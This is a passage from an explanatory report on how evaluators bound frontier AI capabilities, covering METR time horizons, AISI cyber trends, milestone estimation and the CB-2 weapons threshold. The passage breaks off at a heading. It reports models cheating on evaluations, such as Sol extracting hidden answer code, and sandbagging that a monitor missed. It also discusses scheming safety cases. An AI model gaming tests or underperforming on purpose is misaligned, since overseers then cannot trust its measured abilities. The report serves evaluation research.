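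Abilities that appear abruptly make it particularly hard to set an upper bound. If every earlier model scored no better than chance, the scores don't show when the ability will appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in less capable models. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data and fitted a formula for how the amount of data changed the point at which the ability appeared. In some cases, the formula let them predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability without fine-tuning.

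A fourfold extrapolation is modest, and it held only in some cases. All four benchmarks also had correct answers to train on, which an evaluator may not have.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the benchmark scores of future models. They tested six methods on past results from 38 models, then chose a two-step method. It first uses a model's release date to predict its general ability, measured by a rating based on people's preferences between models' answers. It then uses that rating to predict the model's benchmark score.

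Pimpale and colleagues forecast that at the beginning of 2026, agents with little elicitation would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, while state-of-the-art agents would solve 87%. The 33-point gap shows how much an evaluator's trend depends on the elicitation effort behind the scores used to fit it. They added that even the higher forecast might be too low, because they had not accounted for recent gains from letting models do more computation when answering.

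### A projection from METR's January table

METR's *time horizon* allows comparisons of models over a long period, even as old benchmarks become too easy. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, according to METR's fitted curve. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

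METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. It also gave three doubling times, depending on where the trend begins. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, so an evaluator could have projected its horizon $h$ with

$$h = 320 \times 2^{73/d},$$

where $d$ is the doubling time in days.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Projected horizon |
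|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 6.9 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7.9 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 9.4 hours |

METR later measured Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, about a quarter above the fastest projection. Taken at face value, the two measurements imply a doubling in about 63 days.

The miss is uncertain because METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Starting from 729 minutes, even the slowest doubling time gives 15.7 hours. METR also revised its method between the two measurements. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a correction on 3 March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's estimate had fallen by the full 20%, the fastest projection would have been only about seven and a half hours, which would make the miss larger.

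A prediction interval would have been a safer guide. METR's January comparison lists new time horizons for five models released in 2025: 60, 121, 101, 214 and 320 minutes. Fitting a straight line to their logarithms against release date gives a doubling time of about 118 days and a projection of 9 hours for Opus 4.6. The measured result is well within the 95% prediction interval of about 3 to 25 hours. But the upper limit is nearly five times the measured horizon of Opus 4.5, which was released only 73 days before Opus 4.6. For a model released a year after Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives a central projection of 50 hours and an interval of 8 to about 310 hours.

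Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the five results as independent when METR obtained them from the same tasks.

The central line has since been quite accurate. It gives about 31 hours for 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because METR had added much longer tasks to its test.

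### What the horizon measures

The uncertainty in a single model's estimate can be larger than the change an evaluator wants to project. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the set did little to limit the estimate from above.

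The estimate also depends on which tasks are in the set. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would put it within the range of the three projections. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considered the high scores legitimate. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly criticizes the 2025 trend because the leading models had horizons of one to four hours that year and only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range.

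In one respect, the measure can even move the wrong way. METR models the probability that a model succeeds at a task of length $t$ as

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Failures on very short tasks push the fitted curve towards a shallow slope, which can extend it further to the right. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The altered results were strictly better, yet the headline number was worse.

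METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the scoring rules can matter. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
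|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring how reliably the model does what people ask. It is less cautious for setting an upper bound on ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success could overstate ability, since finding a hidden answer does not show that the model could have worked it out. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

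METR nevertheless concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It relied partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR was using the trend to set an upper bound where direct measurement had failed, and that bound may well have been right. But an evaluator who uses the trend to estimate Sol's capabilities cannot then count Sol as further evidence for the trend.

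METR has not encouraged people to read its numbers as precise. A main author on the original time-horizon paper wrote in METR (2026) that many readers overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support.

### Earlier models may also have been held back

If evaluators had missed the same proportion of every model's ability, the slope of the trend would still be right. For example, if each model's measured horizon were half its true one, the doubling time would be correct, and an evaluator who knew about the missing half could multiply the projection by two. The slope can be wrong if the proportion missed changes from one model to the next.

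UK AISI's cyber tests provide some evidence of such a change. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI says that it limits a model to 2.5 million *tokens* (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but AISI says it understates what leading models can do. In simulated attacks on company networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably still improve beyond that. Recent models benefited disproportionately from the larger allowance. A trend fitted under a fixed limit could therefore understate each new model's ability by more than it understated the previous model's.

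Removing the limit would not fix the trend, because the models would then succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

The software around a model can distort comparisons too. When METR moved its tests to a different software platform in January, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly worse. METR thought this was reasonable evidence that the old agent software had elicited slightly more from them. The effect was small compared with the other uncertainties, but a trend that combines results from different setups may partly reflect changes in elicitation.

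Evaluators also need to know whether earlier models were sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. This makes GPT-5's results a more trustworthy basis for extrapolation. The same check would be less reassuring for Astra, because a similar monitor missed most of its covert sandbagging.

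### When the pace changes

A trend that fits past models well can still fail for the next one. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would multiply task length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

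AISI had checked whether the 4.7-month estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This was a sensible check on the past data, but it could not show whether the estimate would hold for models unlike those in the sample. Because scores on its longest tasks were near-perfect and only six tasks were eight hours or longer, AISI could not tell whether the two new models represented a single jump or a faster trend. It had described its exponential curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

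METR has more reason to use an exponential curve for its own data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise ever more steeply. METR has not used an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and the early part of such a curve looks exponential anyway. With an S-shaped curve, small differences in the data could also produce very different estimates of where growth will end. The LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* goes further and argues for the claim in its title.

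Past forecasts have been too cautious as well as too bold. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. A METR staff member calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in March, the staff member wrote that forecasts made a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

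Whether a model has broken the trend also depends on which trend is used. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus's response to METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, points out that the model was not far off trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines many benchmarks. This is a reasonable argument against the claim that all abilities have suddenly accelerated. It is less helpful for bounding cyber ability, because a model can be close to the trend overall and still be exceptional at cyber tasks.

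The curve itself may also change, because developers now use AI models to build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Outsiders can't properly check these figures, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

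Even so, an acceleration of this size would soon exceed the margin in most projections. If a horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. If the doubling time falls to two months just after the evaluator fits the line, it grows 64-fold. The prediction interval doesn't allow for such a change, because it is calculated on the assumption that the same line continues.

In a withheld-answer test, an evaluator measures how often a trend fails by hiding the most recent models' scores, fitting the line to the earlier ones, and counting how many hidden scores exceed the upper limit. If the limit is meant to hold 95% of the time and three of the last ten models exceeded it, the evaluator should widen the interval. Only a handful of leading models come out each year, which is enough to detect a badly overconfident method but not to establish that a limit holds 95% of the time.

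### Tasks with no scores to extrapolate

All of these forecasts concern tasks that someone can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's November update also included work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

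If every model so far has failed to produce a useful evaluation, the fitted line stays at zero and predicts that the next model will score zero too. This gives very little information about how close the next model is to producing a useful evaluation. METR could ask its researchers for finer-grained ratings, but it would then have to show that the ratings reflected usefulness and not just polish.

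One could also treat a trend on checkable tasks as an upper limit on performance in less orderly work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what models can do in practice. He estimates from internal company data published in 2026 that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. A general capability index implies 80% success on tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

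We can't assume that a benchmark trend is an upper bound on practical ability, because the company data don't show that benchmarks always exaggerate it. Those data come from ordinary use, where researchers sometimes give vague instructions or ask for things that can't be done. Naam adjusts the OpenAI figure for this, but nobody was trying to elicit the models' best work, so the results are still lower bounds. They are also rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

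The ten-year research plan does not have even this kind of record. A committee could rate plans from a series of models, but the ratings would rise faster than the plans' quality if the models were improving mainly at persuasion, and would level off too early if the committee could no longer tell good plans from excellent ones.

Some parts of research produce results that people can check. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. An evaluator could track these scores across successive models, but would still have to work out what they imply about a whole research project.

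## Bounding a whole task by its parts

Nobody can score a ten-year research plan as a whole, but an evaluator could split it into parts and elicit the model's best performance on each part that has good demonstrations or a reliable check. The results might give an upper limit on how well the model could do the whole task.

| Part of the research plan | Can anyone check it now? |
|---|---|
| Summarise what earlier studies found | Yes, by comparing the summary with the studies |
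| Reanalyse existing data | Mostly, by repeating the analysis |
| Predict the results of short experiments | Yes, within weeks |
| Put the experiments in a sensible order | Only by expert opinion |
| Choose the central hypothesis | No |

What these scores imply about the whole plan depends on how the parts relate to it.

### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

Let $A_1, \dots, A_k$ be the events that the model completes each of $k$ parts. The chance that it completes all of them is a product of conditional chances,

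$$P(A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_k) = P(A_1)\, P(A_2 \mid A_1) \cdots P(A_k \mid A_1, \dots, A_{k-1}),$$

where each factor is the chance of completing a part when the model has already completed the earlier ones. The model can't complete all the parts more often than it completes any single one, so

$$P(A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_k) \le \min_i P(A_i).$$

Both formulas concern the list of parts. To say anything about the goal itself, $G$, the evaluator needs a further premise. The parts are jointly *sufficient* if completing them all achieves the goal, and in that case

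$$P(G) \ge P(A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_k).$$

A part is *necessary* if every route to the goal passes through it, which gives

$$P(G) \le P(A_i).$$

Suppose a burglar can pick the lock and walk through the front door 30% of the time. Those steps are enough to get into the house, so the burglar can get in at least 30% of the time. The true rate could be much higher, because there may be an open window. To put an upper limit on that rate, we would need the burglar's success rate on a step that every way in requires, such as climbing the wall around the garden.

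A lower bound therefore needs a complete list of parts, but an upper bound needs only one necessary part that the model is bad at.

### The product and the bottleneck

Suppose a task has ten stages and a model completes each one 90% of the time, given that it has completed the earlier ones. Its estimated success rate on the whole task is $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$. If the evaluator's elicitation missed 5 points at every stage, the true rate is $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$, which is 25 points higher. The relative error is larger when the stages are harder. Ten stages at 50% give about 0.1%, so a 10-point gap at each stage would put the true rate at about 0.6%, six times the estimate.

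Now suppose that one of the ten stages is necessary and the model can complete it at most 2% of the time. Success on the whole task is then capped at 2%, even if the model is perfect at the other nine stages. If elicitation underestimated the model's success rate on that stage by 5 percentage points, the cap rises to 7%, and errors on the other stages don't affect it. The evaluator can therefore use the whole elicitation budget on one necessary stage, and can choose one that has trusted demonstrations or a verifiable reward.

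The 2% has to be a ceiling for the stage, with an allowance for whatever the elicitation missed, and not just a measured score.

Where a stage has no test, experts sometimes estimate its probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how specialists judge the likelihood of each step of a scenario, given a measured AI capability. A computer then draws thousands of values from the range of estimates for each step and reports the spread of outcomes. This spread can be far too narrow if the draws are independent. With ten stages, each somewhere between 85% and 95%, independent draws put the overall probability between about 29% and 43% in most runs. But an evaluator who used the same weak elicitation method on every stage has probably made the same kind of mistake on all of them. The overall probability could then be as low as 20%, if every stage is at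 85%, or as high as 60%, if every stage is at 95%.

Some evidence suggests that long tasks behave like chains of this kind. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a simple model explains AI agents' results on METR's research-engineering tasks. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a person would need for the task. Ord suggests that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one fails the whole task, though he leaves open whether the pattern holds for other sets of tasks.

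A constant failure rate does not fit the data exactly. It implies that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time should be about 3 times shorter than those it completes 50% of the time, but METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that they were 4 to 6 times shorter. Multiplying the 80% success rates of four to six chained tasks gives between 41% and 26%, which underestimated the 50% that models achieved on tasks of that total length. This may be because models can recover from errors. METR's reading of transcripts suggested that they had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

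### Milestones and expert help

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimated very low success rates by breaking tasks into parts. If a model completes a task once in a thousand attempts, a hundred attempts will probably all fail, and the evaluator will learn little from them.

In their *milestone method*, evaluators list the steps that the model must complete in order. They start the model at the beginning of each step, as if it had already finished the earlier ones, and measure how often it completes that step. Multiplying these success rates gives an estimate for the whole task. If the one-in-a-thousand task has three steps with a 10% chance each, a hundred runs per step should produce about ten successes on each, enough for a usable estimate of each rate.

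For steps that the model never completes, they proposed *expert best-of-N*. Whenever the model has to act, it writes $N$ possible next actions, and the evaluators sort them by how probable the model considers them. An expert reads down the list and picks the first one that should make progress. If the expert picks the $i$-th action at a step, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

$$\frac{1}{i(i+1)},$$

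which is one half for the first action on the list, one sixth for the second and one twelfth for the third. The more help the model needs, the lower the estimate.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete, and both underestimated the success rate. The tasks involved running code and solving logic and maths problems, and the researchers chose them because each step depended on the one before. They ran GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 on every task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times on each milestone. The full runs gave the success rate that the estimates should have matched, so this was in effect a withheld-answer test. The table shows six of the ten tasks.

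| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Its upper limit | Expert best-of-N estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a program | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Marathon calculation | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 0.0% | 25% |
| Debug a program | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 5.0% | 40% |
| Find the sum of freon volumes | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 0.4% | 79% |
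| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% | 96% |

The milestone estimate was below the actual success rate on all ten tasks. On seven of them, the actual rate was above the upper limit of the estimate's 97.5% interval. Two of those seven misses were smaller than 2 points, which could easily be chance with 100 runs, but the misses on the scavenger hunt and the freon task were 31 and 26 points.

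The multiplication itself did not cause the misses. When Højmark and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the model also submitted the right answer to every milestone in order, the interval missed on just one task. On the scavenger hunt, 79 of the 100 full runs ended with the right final answer, but only 46 met this stricter standard. In the other 33, the model reached the goal without passing every milestone as listed. Passing every milestone was sufficient but not necessary for success, so the product of the milestone probabilities was a lower bound on the success rate.

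These tasks suited the method well. Højmark and colleagues expect larger errors on realistic work such as debugging a large program, where a model could sensibly start in several places.

Expert best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates bore little relation to the actual success rates, because it cuts the estimate by at least half at every step, including steps that almost any action would complete. Repeated doubling is a trivial task with eight milestones, and eight halvings give 1 in 256, or 0.4%. The method gave the same estimate for a task that the model completed 96% of the time. Adding more trivial steps would lower the estimate further without making the task harder, so no formula can convert the amount of expert help into a success rate. The method can still help find out whether a model can produce a rare action at all.

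### What forty failures can rule out

Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone of one of Phuong and colleagues' four-milestone tasks. Phuong and colleagues calculated that the chance of completing the task in one attempt was below 1 in 2,700.

A user or a model in deployment can try more than once, though. How much this helps depends on whether a failure destroys earlier progress, as Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show. Let $p$ be the chance of passing each of $k$ milestones, and let $B$ be the number of attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. When the chances are small, the probability of finishing is approximately

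$$B p^k \quad \text{if every failure sends the model back to the start,}$$

$$\frac{(Bp)^k}{k!} \quad \text{if the model keeps every milestone it has passed.}$$

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this distinction to the record of forty failures. They asked how many attempts a model could make before that record was no longer enough to conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing was at most 1%.

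At that level of confidence, forty failures cannot rule out a success rate of $p \approx 8.8\%$ at each milestone. If each failure sends the model back to the start, its chance of finishing in $B$ attempts is at most $(B-3)p^4$, which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this limit to 185 attempts. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts, and its chance of finishing is guaranteed to stay below 1% only up to 10 attempts.

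The difference is even clearer with 100 attempts. Given the forty failures, a model that has to start again each time has at most a 0.6% chance of finishing, while a model that keeps its progress could still have a 98% chance.

More testing can't always make up for this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a task with four milestones and a million attempts. To claim that the chance of completion is below 1 in 10,000, they calculate that an evaluator would need to see about 1,200 failures if a failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if it erases none. When the model can save its progress at only some points, the tests should concentrate on the longest stretches between those points, because with enough attempts the model will get through the short ones.

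The calculation assumes that the model can't skip a milestone and that success rates measured from prepared starting points are at least as high as those in deployment. It also fails if success at different milestones depends on a shared factor. Suppose some hidden factor is favourable 10% of the time, and the model completes every milestone when it is favourable and none otherwise. Two milestones tested separately would each have a 10% success rate. Multiplying the rates gives 1%, but the model completes both milestones 10% of the time.

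A sandbagging model could produce this pattern if a single cue determined whether it tried. The bottleneck rule would still give the right limit of 10%, as long as the cue appeared as often in the tests as in deployment.

Without an assumption about shared causes, splitting the task may not lower the cap on its success rate. The forty failures show only that at least one milestone has a success rate of 8.8% or less, so a single attempt at the whole task has at most an 8.8% chance of success. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have given the same cap. Splitting is still useful when nobody can score the whole task, but the lower figure from multiplying depends on an assumption that the tests did not check.

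### A 32-step network range

UK AISI built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, according to The Decoder.

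A model that completes an average of 16 out of 32 steps could have very different chances of finishing the task. If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt, the average would imply a success rate of about 95% per step and a 22% chance of completing all 32. If the first 16 steps were easy and the next one impossible, the chance would be zero. To put an upper bound on the model's chance of finishing, an evaluator needs to know where its attempts stopped, whether they all stopped at the same step, and whether there was a way around the steps where they stopped.

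Even a real bottleneck for one model may not last. Mythos Preview got only six steps further than Opus 4.6 on average, yet it sometimes finished. The Decoder later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With ten attempts each, the difference between the two versions could be chance, but both results show that an average of halfway through a task is a poor safety margin.

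AISI built the range because capture-the-flag exercises test skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps. Mythos Preview completed 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises. An evaluator who treated the range as 32 such exercises in a row would have predicted success about once in 24,000 attempts. That prediction assumes that each step is as hard as an exercise, which nobody had claimed, and that the model gets only one try at each step, when it can often retry. But evaluators usually have tests only for skills that resemble a task's steps, and multiplying those scores can give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of thousands.

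### Looking for a necessary part of the research plan

A model could write a good ten-year plan without first choosing the right central hypothesis, even though that step looks necessary. Suppose the evaluator tests a model on diseases that scientists now understand, giving it only the evidence available before they did, and finds that it picks the right hypothesis 2% of the time. Its chance of writing a good plan could still be higher than 2%, because the plan could begin with cheap experiments that test twenty hypotheses at once, or it could screen thousands of existing drugs without any hypothesis about the cause. A drug found by screening could be useful even if nobody knew how it worked, as aspirin was for decades.

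Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro ran into the same difficulty. It relied on the premise that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. If both are necessary, showing that the model lacks either one is enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* looked for counterexamples to this premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop a bad change to an important system, and no stealth was required.

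The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures were both accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. A model trying to cause a similar failure might need some stealth to get its change accepted. But the CrowdStrike case is enough that the developer would have to show why a single harmful change needs stealth at the level of the best humans. The reviewers found that DeepMind had supported this point with little more than an analogy to human employees.

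When a task has several routes, the evaluator can look for a bottleneck in each. If $r$ stands for a route and $i$ for a part of it, the chance of reaching the goal satisfies

$$P(G) \le \sum_r \min_{i \in r} P(A_i) + P(\text{success by a route nobody listed}).$$

Three listed routes, each with a 2% bottleneck, together contribute at most 6 percentage points. There is no test for the last term, and it probably grows with the model's capability, because a more capable model can find routes that people wouldn't think of.

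The cyber template handles this term with a separate claim that the breakdown is complete. Goemans and colleagues concede that developers may be unable to foresee new kinds of attack, so they recommend watching for these after deployment and revising the safety case if one appears. This is reasonable for a service the developer can withdraw, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has to state now how good a research plan a model could write.

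Combining the parts of a task can be harder than doing any one of them. A model might be very good at summarising studies, analysing data and predicting the results of short experiments, but still choose a poor sequence of experiments. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to measure this on simple tasks. In one, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower, using noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. The researchers measure how well the model does each subtask separately, calculate how well it would do the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compare this with its actual performance. If the model falls short, it may lack the skill to combine the parts, or it may not be using its abilities fully. An evaluator who wants an upper bound on the model's ability has to allow for the second explanation.

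If combining is both necessary and difficult, it would make a good bottleneck, but in the research plan it is one of the parts that nobody can check. Developers can most easily train models on the parts with good checks, so those parts are the least likely to limit a capable model.

Retries can remove a 2% bottleneck too, but only where someone can recognise a success. A model can retry a coding task until the tests pass, but to find out which of a hundred hypotheses is right, it would have to wait for experiments, each of which takes time and money.

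A person or another AI system may also supply the missing part. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to assess the risk from interactions between AI systems as well as from each system alone. If a scientist provides the hypothesis for a research plan, a cap that was valid for the model working alone might no longer hold, so the evaluator has to state what help the claim allows for.

### Physical and informational bottlenecks

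Some bottlenecks don't depend on the model's ability. If a treatment's success is defined as patients surviving five years, no one can observe that success after three. If existing evidence leaves two hypotheses equally likely, no one can pick the right one more than half the time. Better elicitation cannot change either limit, so both are more dependable bounds than a low test score.

But these limits often apply to something other than what the evaluator wants to bound. The five-year wait limits how soon anyone can confirm that a treatment works, but a model could write an excellent plan today. The 50% limit applies to guessing between the hypotheses, but a good plan would test both. The evaluator also has to show that the evidence really is evenly balanced. A more able model might find a pattern in published data that every human reader had missed, in which case the 50% limit would hold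 only for those readers.

An economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows how a bottleneck can hold even with unlimited computing power. Let $L$ be the amount of human labour and $\alpha$ the share of research tasks that AI can do. The remaining tasks need people. Let $\sigma$, which is between 0 and 1, measure how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. With unlimited computing power, research capacity reaches

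$$\overline{R} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

and no more. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and AI can do half of the tasks, capacity can never exceed four times what people could achieve alone. If AI can do 90% of them the cap rises to 100 times, and at 99% it is 10,000 times. The cap is always finite, but its height depends heavily on the last few tasks that AI supposedly can't do. An evaluator who thought the share was 90% when it was really 99% would set the cap a hundred times too low.

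## Two hard cases: novel weapons and automated research

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even when nobody can establish the limits of its ability. They have claimed that their models fall short of a stated level for two of the most serious risks, new kinds of weapon and the automation of AI research. As with the ten-year research plan, nobody has demonstrations of the best possible work on these tasks or a quick way to score an attempt.

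### The claim about novel weapons

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold, CB-2, for help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a model crosses this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team with such a model could complete the whole project without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while only vetted partners can use Mythos 5.

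Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It placed the model near the threshold and thought the model could probably speed up an expert team and materially raise the team's chance of success. The upper-bound claim is therefore only that the model cannot replace a world-leading specialist.

Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work, so its evidence comes from proxy tasks and expert opinion.

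| Evidence | Result | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Six two-person teams used the model to plan a beneficial project | Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams | No |
| Two automated tests on unpublished biological data | Matched top human performers on one; scored highest of the models on the other | No |
| Experts probed the model's knowledge and planning | They called it the strongest model they had evaluated | No |
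| Five three-person teams used the model to plan a harmful scenario | Every plan had critical gaps | Yes |
| Experts judged the originality of its ideas | It rarely went beyond published work in a way they considered new | Yes |
| Experts judged its strategic sense | It carried out plans containing flaws that it had itself noticed | Yes |

Anthropic describes success on each automated test as necessary but not sufficient for the wider ability the test is meant to indicate. A failure could have supported an upper bound on that ability, because a model that can't do a necessary part of a task can't do the whole task. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so they provide no upper bound.

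The planning exercise gave the strongest single signal that the model might have reached CB-2. The teams worked for 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic takes the teams' ranking to suggest that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with only six teams, if the ranking were random, generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five. All six teams also had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

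### What carries the CB-2 finding

Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace a leading specialist, mainly because experts saw in it too little of the original thinking and good strategic sense needed to develop a novel weapon.

The experts may not have been able to recognise the ability they were looking for. When the model went beyond the published literature, they had to use their own expertise, without laboratory results, to separate promising ideas from speculation. They could have dismissed a good idea or admired one that would fail, making the model look weaker or stronger than it is.

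Even if the experts judged the ideas correctly, the model might have had better ones that nobody elicited. Anthropic expects better prompts and surrounding software to reduce some of the faults its testers found, such as inventing citations and losing track of constraints in long sessions. It also says getting the best scientific work from a model still takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several rounds of revision. Anthropic counts this as a reason to doubt that high test scores predict performance in ordinary use. That seems right for most users, but the CB-2 threshold concerns a well-resourced team, which could hire people with those skills.

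The claim's safety margin can't be measured, because there is no measure of either the model's originality or the originality a weapon would require. Anthropic relies on safeguards to make up for some of this uncertainty. Fable 5 has filters that block advanced biological research, and vetted users can apply for access without them. However, Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that tried hard could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model, for instance by stealing its weights. It doesn't believe such states are currently prioritising this. If one succeeded, the safeguards would no longer help, and the model's own limits would matter much more.

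### Fine-tuning and sandbagging checks

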